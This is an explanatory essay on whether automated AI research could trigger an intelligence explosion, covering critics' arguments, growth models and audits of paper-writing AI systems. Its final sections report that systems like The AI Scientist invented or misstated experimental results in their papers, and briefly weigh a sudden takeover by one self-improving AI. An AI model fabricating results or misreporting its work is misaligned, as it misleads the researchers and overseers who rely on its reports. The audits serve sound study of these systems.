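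Hanson explains the same gap through culture. Language and free hands let people accumulate one another's insights, and culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough such support. His explanation doesn't require a special brain design, but it includes a threshold, so it gives little support to anyone who wants to rule thresholds out. Christiano doesn't rule out a sudden jump either. He has put the chance of a one-year doubling with no earlier four-year doubling at about 30 percent.

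### More effort for the same progress

Weak systems may speed up research at first, but they won't set off an explosion if each advance takes much more work than the one before. The AI researcher François Chollet made a version of this objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet describes the brain as one piece of a larger system that includes the body, the environment, other people and culture. He thinks the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence. If he is right, a better "brain" would not automatically make a machine better at designing machines, which Good's argument requires it to do.

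Chollet also treats science as an existing example of a self-improving system. Scientists make tools that help them do more science, yet science advances steadily even as ever more people and money go into it. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep rising with civilisation and AI, but at a linear pace.

Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Chollet had mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower, and Yudkowsky answered that human intelligence would look like one to a chimpanzee. He added that the civilisation of 2017 would look like magic to people in 1517. This second example helps Chollet, because people in 1517 had much the same brains as people in 2017, and the civilisation around them changed.

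A better example from the same reply is the game of Go, at which AI had recently improved very fast without rewriting itself. Go programs can practise against themselves on a simulated board, so their environment hardly slows them down. Much AI research also happens on computers, but its experiments can take far more compute than a game of Go.

The best data on the increasing effort that progress requires come from economics. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's report on an earlier draft, *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), puts the decline in semiconductor research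 productivity at about 6.8 percent a year, a rate that halves what each researcher achieves about every ten years. Bloom and colleagues explain that exponential growth continued only because large increases in effort made up for the decline.

These figures are a serious problem for the premise that gains don't shrink. But they come from research done by people, and better chips don't create more people. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared the way better technology leads to more research to compound interest, with a technology at level *y* improving at rate *my*, where *m* is a constant. He concluded that once an AI did its own research, progress would either peter out or accelerate explosively, which he called "FOOM". A pace that people could follow would require returns to diminish in exactly the right way, which he thought unlikely.

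A commenter on the post pointed out that the equation doesn't support this, because the constant *m* can have any value. If *m* is 0.07 a year, the technology doubles every ten years, and if *m* is 7, it doubles about every five weeks.

Hanson's broader objection to such calculations was that dozens of factors usually develop together, each speeding up some of the others, and the total still tends to grow at an ordinary exponential rate. Anyone who picks two factors that speed each other up, and leaves out diminishing returns, can make a curve go to infinity.

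The chip figures allow a better reply than Yudkowsky's equation. If the number of researchers doubled about every ten years while chip density doubled every two, density doubled about five times for each doubling of the workforce. If each doubling of density also doubled the number of automated researchers, effort would grow much faster than the difficulty of the work, and progress would accelerate even though ideas kept getting harder to find. This is only an illustration, since denser chips don't do research by themselves and making them takes factories. But it shows that the finding of Bloom and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, because the outcome depends on how fast difficulty rises compared with effort.

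In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that a claim of such extreme growth needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't supply it. The rising difficulty of finding ideas and the physical limits on hardware also count against the claim. The 2022 draft called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend because it doesn't require Thorstad to show that an explosion won't happen.

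Physical limits are the weaker part of Thorstad's case, since a limit prevents a jump only if it lies close to the present level. The limit is usually conjectured to lie far above human intelligence, as in LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a draft paper that argues against the recent philosophical critics, defends a more modest hypothesis than the one Thorstad attacks, about a period of rapid technological progress after AI systems become able to contribute to AI research. Someone could accept that hypothesis and still agree with Thorstad that nobody has shown why intelligence should rise by orders of magnitude.

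### Delays that better AI can't remove

Good's argument also requires that nothing else limit the pace. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) class AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though they transformed society. They reject the view of AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into stages: researchers invent a method such as the language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, a few people start using it, and finally everyone else adapts. Each stage takes time, and a better model speeds up only some of them.

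Narayanan's evidence includes Altman's figures on daily use of ChatGPT's more advanced reasoning models. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, quotes the figures as fewer than 1 percent of free users and fewer than 7 percent of paying users. Narayanan concludes that people's habits and skills are the real bottleneck, and he doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception.

Slow adoption is a good argument against a sudden jump in the economy, but a weaker one against a sudden jump in AI research. A company that trains a better research agent can use it in its own laboratory without waiting for the public to adopt it, so an intelligence explosion could begin there before most offices have learned to use earlier models. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes faster improvement in models, which it predicts, from wider economic effects, which depend on deployment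 and adoption.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) discuss the two case studies from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They accept that AI can speed up narrow work with a checkable result, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. The agents in the case studies lacked research judgement, and even if later ones have it, limited compute or the need for data from real-world experiments could slow progress.

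They also expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet, because some have no effect until other obstacles are gone. Few people saw the importance of energy infrastructure, for example, until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. This is plausible but hard to test, since a critic can always predict one more obstacle. They write that people should expect dramatic returns if the bottlenecks turn out to be easy to remove, but that if many are hard to remove, the overall speed-up will stay small because of Amdahl's law. They acknowledge that their known position in the debate could influence how they do the research, and say they sought out collaborators who didn't all share it.

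### What each critic denies

Chollet comes closest to denying that there is a threshold. He argues that civilisation already improves itself, and that the environment would still be the limit if people were taken out of AI research. Thorstad can accept that AI might someday do all of AI research, but he doubts that this would produce the growth others expect. A fully automated researcher would therefore not prove him wrong unless extraordinary growth followed. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 position on the effects on society is similar, since they expect the usual delays even if recursive self-improvement arrives.

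Christiano and Hanson both expect enormous change but deny that it will be abrupt. In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson writes that the world economy is likely to go through a transition of roughly a decade, after which it may double every few months or faster. But in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he puts the probability of a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI at "much less than one percent". Such a takeover would require an advance that was very large, improved abilities broadly, and stayed secret within one project for a long time, and he considers each of these rare.

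Whether the threshold is near is a separate question. Hanson places his transition sometime in the next few centuries, and he told AI Impacts in an interview that it was probably too early to work on the risks of advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 findings also suggest that the threshold isn't close, though they call them tentative and plan to repeat the tests with newer models. New evidence about what AI systems can do could quickly overturn the view that the threshold isn't close. It would not refute Christiano in the same way, because he expects imperfect systems to speed up research well before any can do it alone.

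## What growth models say about automated research

Economists use a standard equation to weigh growing research effort against the rising difficulty that Bloom and colleagues found. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe whole economies, and people who study the intelligence explosion have since applied it to AI software.

### The standard equation

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI software gets out of a given amount of compute. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good system. Let R stand for research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the equation is:

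dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

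growth rate = R^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers and a β of 0.5, the growth rate falls by 29 percent every time efficiency doubles. An industry can avoid the slowdown by hiring more researchers, as chip makers did.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Research effort then depends on how many copies the chips can run, so R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R, and again leaving out a constant, gives:

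growth rate = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if they are equal, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. Researchers usually express this comparison as the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When r is above 1, each doubling of cumulative effort enlarges the automated workforce by more than the next doubling requires.

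For example, suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. Each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the one before (6 months, then 5.6, then 5.2). These times add up to about 90 months, so in the model infinitely many doublings fit into seven and a half years. If β is 0.75 instead, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the one before (6 months, then 6.7, then 7.4). Efficiency still grows without limit, but at a slowing rate.

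### Why r above 1 need not mean a fast change

These two cases look similar for some time. After two years, efficiency has risen about 23-fold in the accelerating case and 11-fold in the slowing one. In the accelerating case, the growth rate takes 45 months to double, and by then the software is about a thousand times as efficient as at the start. The growth rate takes 81 months to reach ten times its starting value, which requires a ten-billion-fold improvement in efficiency. The software might well reach some practical limit first.

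So r determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the length of the first doubling and on the difference between λ and β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) works through a much faster case. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, each averaged from estimates for three areas of AI, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

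A λ of 1.40 is odd, though, because most versions of the model assume that λ can't exceed 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Keeping the same r but lowering λ to 1 lengthens the 17 months to about 23, which is still fast.

An r below 1 doesn't rule out a sudden change either, because research effort could jump when research is automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an automated workforce of about 20 million, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

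Even a much smaller jump in effort would produce a large and abrupt speed-up without an intelligence explosion. If effort rises only tenfold in the slowing example, where r is 0.8, progress immediately becomes four times as fast, with efficiency doubling every month and a half. Progress then slows, but takes about three and a half years to return to the old pace. In that time efficiency doubles about 13 times, compared with 7 times at the old pace.

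The equation is least reliable for jumps like this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) points out that it sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, which implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists also developed the equation for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, not by orders of magnitude.

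### Whether growth could reach infinity

Nobody in this debate seems to expect literally infinite efficiency, but the infinity in the equation affects how abrupt people imagine the change to be. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) traces the infinity to the assumption that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In the accelerating example above, the fiftieth doubling would take about six days, but Chan and colleagues note that a single training run can currently take three months or more.

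Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". If this time has a minimum, only a finite number of trips fit before any given date, and each adds a finite improvement, so growth can't reach infinity by that date. Even if the trips keep getting shorter, that may not be enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit. But if each takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 version, infinitely many fit into a finite time.

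Ord's result still allows an explosion in the ordinary sense. Even with a fixed generation time, each generation can bring a larger proportional gain than the one before, and growth can outpace any exponential curve. Model developers might also shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. But growth could become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time kept shrinking towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

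Ord also observes that a model of efficiency describes a "labour explosion", in which the number of copies of a system keeps growing but the system needn't become more intelligent. Vinge's doubt about a dog's mind running at high speed therefore applies to the standard equation too. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

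### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers need to know how fast some kind of software improved and how fast the effort behind it grew. Neither is easy to measure. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, compare methods across several kinds of software. Their best data come from the chess program Stockfish and give an r of 0.825. Their ranges for other software are wide, and most include 1.

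Other publications have simplified these results. *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, uses about 1.25 as the survey's typical value for software, but allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the related parameter. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that returns may be high enough for explosive growth, but that the evidence isn't conclusive.

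Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts r between 1 and 4 by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research inputs grew. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) used data on computer vision, the field of AI that interprets images, and estimated a central value of 1.2. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes these figures in a comparison and also contains the newest estimate, from October 2026.

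Most estimates for AI measure how much less compute it takes to train a model of a given quality. Tadepalli mainly measures how much less compute it takes to run one, because that determines how many automated researchers fit on a company's chips. His main evidence is the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, after removing the effect of better hardware. He combines this with three estimates based on training and finds that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

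| Estimate | Software | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| | Computer vision | not given here | 0.82–2.42 |
| | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | not given here | 0.46–3.67 |
| | Solvers for logic problems | not given here | 1.28–6.90 |
| | Linear programming (planning within limits) | not given here | 0.25–3.10 |
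| Eth and Davidson | AI software | none | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the running of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The highest central value, 1.89 for language models, is uncertain because it depends on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers on language processing and deep learning. That count misses ideas from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. Their figures based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute instead imply an r of about 0.95, which is below 1.

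Erdil and his co-authors also warn that simply dividing the growth rate of results by the growth rate of effort probably overstates r substantially in computer chess. Tadepalli's estimate uses this method, and Eth and Davidson's uses a similar one.

Rapid growth in compute while the software was improving probably inflates the estimates too. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when developers train on a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they don't. Some past "software" progress might therefore not have happened on a fixed stock of chips, which is the situation the model describes. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, including better scaffolds, so the true r could also be higher. The estimates show that r above 1 is plausible, but they can't show that it is more likely than not.

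### The last human tasks

The equation above assumes that AI already does all of the research. Amdahl's law describes what happens before then. If AI does a share f of the work and does it s times as fast as people, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a project would take people 100 days, and AI works 100 times as fast. If AI does 90 percent of the work, its part takes 0.9 days and the human part still takes 10, so the project goes about 9 times as fast. At 99 percent automation, the project takes just under two days and goes about 50 times as fast. At 100 percent, it takes one day and goes 100 times as fast.

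This is the clearest sense in which the last human tasks form a threshold. Automating the final 1 percent of the work doubles the project's speed, though the rise is continuous. At 99.9 percent automation, the project already goes 91 times as fast as it would without AI. The rise is steeper if the AI is faster. If AI works 10,000 times as fast as people, a project that is 99 percent automated goes 99 times as fast, and a fully automated one goes 10,000 times as fast. Automating the final 1 percent then multiplies the speed by about 100 instead of 2.

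Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs every kind of work in fixed proportions. Researchers can often get around a shortage, for example by running twenty cheap experiments instead of having a person think carefully for a week. Tadepalli's model accounts for this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of 0, no replacement is possible, and his model gives the same ceiling as Amdahl's law. At 90 percent automation, even unlimited AI labour then can't make research more than 10 times as productive. At an elasticity of 0.61, the value he takes from *GATE*, the ceiling for the same level of automation is about 370 times. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well for research tasks.

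In this model, AI never does quite all of the research, but an intelligence explosion can still happen if AI becomes efficient fast enough and the share of work that only people can do shrinks fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit the pace of research. If AI only learns to do more kinds of tasks, the company has to spread the same chips over more work and gains no additional automated researchers.

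Tadepalli estimates the second condition from METR's data on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do, and attributes a little under half of the trend to better software. In his main calculation, the shrinking human share easily meets its condition, with a value of 3.45 against a required 1, while efficiency only just meets its condition, with a value of 1.07.

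When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulated cases. He stresses that this figure depends on the ranges he chose, so it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than any other input.

The part of the calculation that looks safest may be the weaker one, because it assumes that AI can do any task up to a certain length and nothing longer, and it takes the spread of task lengths from only 96 tasks. Choosing a good question may take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If research judgement is the last part of the work that people still do, the length of scored tasks could be a poor guide to how fast the human share is shrinking.

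### Compute as a second input

Researchers also need compute for experiments, and an automated workforce doesn't supply it. Economists often describe a process with two inputs using a CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With K for research compute, L for labour (human or AI) and F for effective research, it is:

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

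Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula simplifies to F = 2KL/(K+L). If K and L both start at 1, F is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises F to 1.8, and a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98. Unlimited labour can at most double it. The ceiling rises quickly with the elasticity and disappears at 1:

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
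|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson puts the maximum speed-up in the second case at about 30-fold. A ceiling can therefore rule out endless acceleration and still allow an enormous change. But most of that gain requires a vast amount of labour. At an elasticity of 0.83, a hundredfold increase in labour produces only a sixfold gain.

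Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for self-sustaining growth. If the elasticity is above 1, growth sustains itself only if r exceeds 1, as in the earlier rule. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as the software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of people could also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

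They then estimated the elasticity from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should buy much more compute per employee when the relative price of compute falls. The companies did so, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58, well above 1.

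But compute may be the wrong measure of how many useful experiments a laboratory can run. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, each useful experiment requires more compute as those models grow. A laboratory whose next model takes ten times as much compute to train can run only a tenth as many full-scale tests on the same chips. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which extra labour is useless without more experiments.

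Better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem. It lets a company run more experiments of a fixed size, but it also makes the newest model more powerful for the same compute. If experiments have to keep up with that model, the company can run only as many as before.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, which especially weakens the second estimate. The first estimate is also uncertain, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. That is just below the dividing line of 1, though the margin of error includes 1.

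Some evidence favours the pessimistic version. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), by a team at the University of Chicago, found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already use very small models to predict some results for large ones. Automated researchers might get better at this, which would make small experiments more valuable.

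Even a middle position, an elasticity of exactly 1, would lower the estimates of r, because the benefit of adding automated researchers would shrink in proportion to labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of that spending, so r has to be multiplied by about a third. Their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1. An explosion would then require an r above 3 before this adjustment, which is near or beyond the top of most published ranges.

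Proposed experiments could replace these guesses with measurements. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies could afford to do this at the largest scale.

All of these calculations hold the supply of chips fixed. Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek in which AI automates hardware research as well. In that model, fast enough automation of both kinds of research could produce explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction to reach researchers, so this route would probably be slower to start. Citing another July 2026 analysis, Chan and colleagues judge that automation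 hasn't yet raised productivity enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that point. They want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, so that r can be estimated better.

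## Systems that carry out a whole study and write the paper

*Autonomous Research Agents* describes Adam, King's robot scientist for yeast genes, as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. Adam did so in 2009, long before language models could write a paper. It recorded its hypotheses and the origin of its results in a form that computers could read, so anyone could trace a claim back to an experiment. Newer systems cover more of the research process, from the first idea to the conclusions. But they mainly produce a paper, and the reader has to work out whether the experiments happened as described.

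### How The AI Scientist produces a paper

The best known of these systems is The AI Scientist, made by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers. The 2024 version modifies a program that a person supplies, and the 2025 version writes its own. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, which appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, describes both.

The system begins by building an archive of research ideas. A user names an area of machine learning, and a language model proposes ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. The model then varies and extends the ideas in the archive. In the 2024 version, it also scores each idea out of ten for interest, novelty and feasibility.

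The system then checks whether each idea is new by searching Semantic Scholar, an online index of research papers. It searches for up to ten rounds and can refine its search terms each time. It discards any idea that is too close to a paper it finds, but it can't detect overlap with a paper the search misses.

The 2024 version runs experiments by editing a template program, such as one that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. It plans up to five experiments, and a coding assistant called Aider changes the program for each one. If the program crashes, Aider reads the error message and tries up to four times to fix the problem. After each experiment, the system writes notes that it later uses to write the paper.

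The 2025 version replaces this single sequence with a tree search. It writes several versions of an experiment, runs them at the same time and chooses which to develop, either trying to repair one that failed or refining a promising one. A model that can read images inspects the graphs, and an unclear label counts as a failure, as a crash does. Each of the four experimental steps, from the first feasibility test to the removal of components, has its own search, which starts from the best version found in the previous step. The system also repeats experiments with different random starting values to see how much the results vary. Producing a paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

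The system writes the paper by filling in a conference template from its notes and graphs, so a mistake in the notes can end up in the paper. It also searches the literature again, for up to 20 rounds, and writes a reason for each citation it adds.

Finally, a program called the Automated Reviewer evaluates the paper. A language model writes five separate reviews, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The model then acts as a senior reviewer and combines the five reviews into a decision to accept or reject.

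### The 2025 workshop test

In 2025 the team had human reviewers judge papers written by the newer version of The AI Scientist. With the organisers' consent, it submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. Workshops are smaller events where researchers often present preliminary work, and this one, I Can't Believe It's Not Better, was for papers on the limits of deep learning, including ideas that hadn't worked. The workshop reviewed 43 papers in total, and the reviewers knew that some came from AI, but not which ones.

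One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance, while the other two scored below it. The successful paper reported a negative result about a method meant to help neural networks combine familiar elements in new ways. The team withdrew it, having decided in advance to withdraw any paper that succeeded because researchers had not yet agreed whether to publish AI-written work. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the paper, although Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected it at the final stage.

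The workshop had a low bar, accepting 70 percent of submissions compared with 32 percent at the main conference. If each of three papers has a 70 percent chance, at least one will get in 97 percent of the time, and about two will on average. One acceptance out of three is therefore a little worse than ordinary workshop submissions would do. The team also reviewed the papers itself and concluded that none was good enough for the main conference. It found citation errors, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong researcher.

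People also gave the system the workshop's theme and filtered its output at each stage, selecting ideas that fitted the theme, code that correctly implemented the idea, and properly formatted papers. They did not edit the papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* argues that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, but among others and at greater cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find the three good ones. Recognising code that properly tests an idea takes research judgement, which people supplied in this experiment.

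*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, has since accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, from the company Intology, and that the paper ranked in the top 8.2 percent of submissions. So an AI-written paper can meet the harder standard of a main conference, but one acceptance doesn't show how often a system can do this or how much help Zochi had.

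### Whether better models write better papers

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* also reports that The AI Scientist produced papers with higher scores when it ran on newer language models. The team tested models released between 2023 and 2025, and papers from the newest models came close, on average, to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. Scores also rose when the system could run more experiments for each paper. Sakana AI calls the improvement with newer models a "scaling law" and expects much more capable versions to follow.

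The Automated Reviewer gave all these scores, so the claim depends on how well it judges papers. The team compared its decisions with ICLR's real ones using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Random guessing would score about 50 percent. The Automated Reviewer scored 66 percent on papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also scored 66 percent in a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees.

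The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers had equal scores but made opposite kinds of error. In the NeurIPS experiment, human reviewers rejected 52 percent of the papers that the other committee accepted, and accepted 17 percent of those it rejected. The Automated Reviewer rejected only 17 percent of the papers that ICLR accepted, but accepted 52 percent of those that ICLR rejected. It is much more lenient, so its approval means less. The comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

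An earlier version of the reviewer was stricter. It rejected nine of the ten human-written papers that Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) gave it in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, although half of the ten had passed human review. Ten papers are too few to measure its accuracy, but the contrast suggests that whether a paper passes automated review depends heavily on the version of the reviewer.

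The same reviewer marked every paper, so leniency alone wouldn't produce a rising trend. The trend probably reflects a real improvement. But the reviewer reads only the finished paper, so it can't tell better experiments from better descriptions of them.

### Systems for other sciences

The AI Scientist runs all its experiments on computers. Three other prominent systems work mainly on biology and other natural sciences, and they divide the work between people and AI differently. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist as a system that generates and ranks hypotheses for goals that scientists set, and Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, as one for making discoveries from data. The third system, Robin, comes from FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory.

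| System | What people supplied | What the system did | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist, in the workshop test | A broad theme, and the selection of outputs | Everything from the idea to the finished paper | The team, which checked the code, and workshop reviewers |
| Co-Scientist | A research goal | Generated and ranked hypotheses | Scientists, who tested some of them in the laboratory |
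| Robin | A disease to treat, and the laboratory work | Proposed hypotheses and experiments, and analysed the results | People, through the laboratory experiments |
| Kosmos | A question and a dataset | Searched the literature, analysed the data and wrote a report | Outside scientists, who judged statements in its reports |

Co-Scientist and Robin are weaker evidence that AI can do research alone, because people carried out the experiments, but they are better evidence that an AI system's ideas can be right. A laboratory experiment is a stronger check than a loop that runs entirely in software, as *Autonomous Research Agents* points out, because the quality of the writing has no effect on whether a drug works on the cells.

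### What audits of the papers found

Beel and colleagues independently tested the 2024 version of The AI Scientist, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its language model. They asked it to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. A third-year undergraduate set up The AI Scientist. He spent about 15 hours writing the template, which used one small dataset of film ratings. The team supplied two starting ideas, and the system added ten of its own.

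The novelty check labelled all twelve ideas as new, but several were not, including a standard way of training on small batches of data. Semantic Scholar already had papers on one of the team's own starting ideas, under exactly the same name.

Five of the twelve experiments never ran because the system couldn't fix errors in its code. It wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. One experiment should have compared four settings but used the same setting every time. Another paper claimed success in saving energy because training time fell from 116 seconds to 115, although the program also used more memory. The median paper cited five works, most of them old, and one paper had a section containing only the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

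The whole set cost $42 in model fees, or $6 a paper, and each paper took about three and a half hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but still considered the system a significant step because it was so fast and cheap. They tested one topic and one dataset with a model that is now old, so the error rates they measured are weak evidence about current systems. The kinds of error they found are stronger evidence, because later audits found them again.

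*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. The researchers took eight papers that had won recognition at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, and reduced each to a description of its hypotheses, experimental design and main findings. Each system then had to write a paper from its own version of each description. The 48 attempts yielded 45 papers, of which eight were too short to review. Automated reviewers accepted ten of the remaining 37.

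Three human experts then reviewed each of those ten papers. In 59 percent of their reviews, they reported invented or unsupported claims. Most of their overall scores were between borderline rejection and rejection. Across the ten papers, the correlation between the human and automated overall scores was only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That figure probably makes the automated reviewers look worse than they are, because the comparison left out every paper they had rejected. The human reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them more suspicious.

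CycleResearcher, one of the six systems, writes papers without running any experiments. Yet its papers did slightly better with the human reviewers than those of the other systems, and they drew the fewest complaints about invented claims, which appeared in 33 percent of reviews. Each paper cost about 46 cents, compared with almost $18 for one from the most expensive system. All three experts strongly rejected that system's one accepted paper. The samples are tiny, and most of the systems used models from 2024 or early 2025, but the result shows how little a reader can tell about the experiments from the paper alone.

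Outsiders often lack the information they need to check further. *Autonomous Research Agents* examined 24 systems and found that 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent had public records of the random starting values or steps needed to reproduce a run. Only 38 percent had any reported method for checking that their results were new.

### How invented results arise

Yang and colleagues point to two causes of invented results. One is that a language model is built to continue a text plausibly, and if a report needs a table of results and the data are missing, a table of realistic numbers is a plausible continuation. The other is that developers train models to be helpful and finish what they start, so stopping looks like failure.

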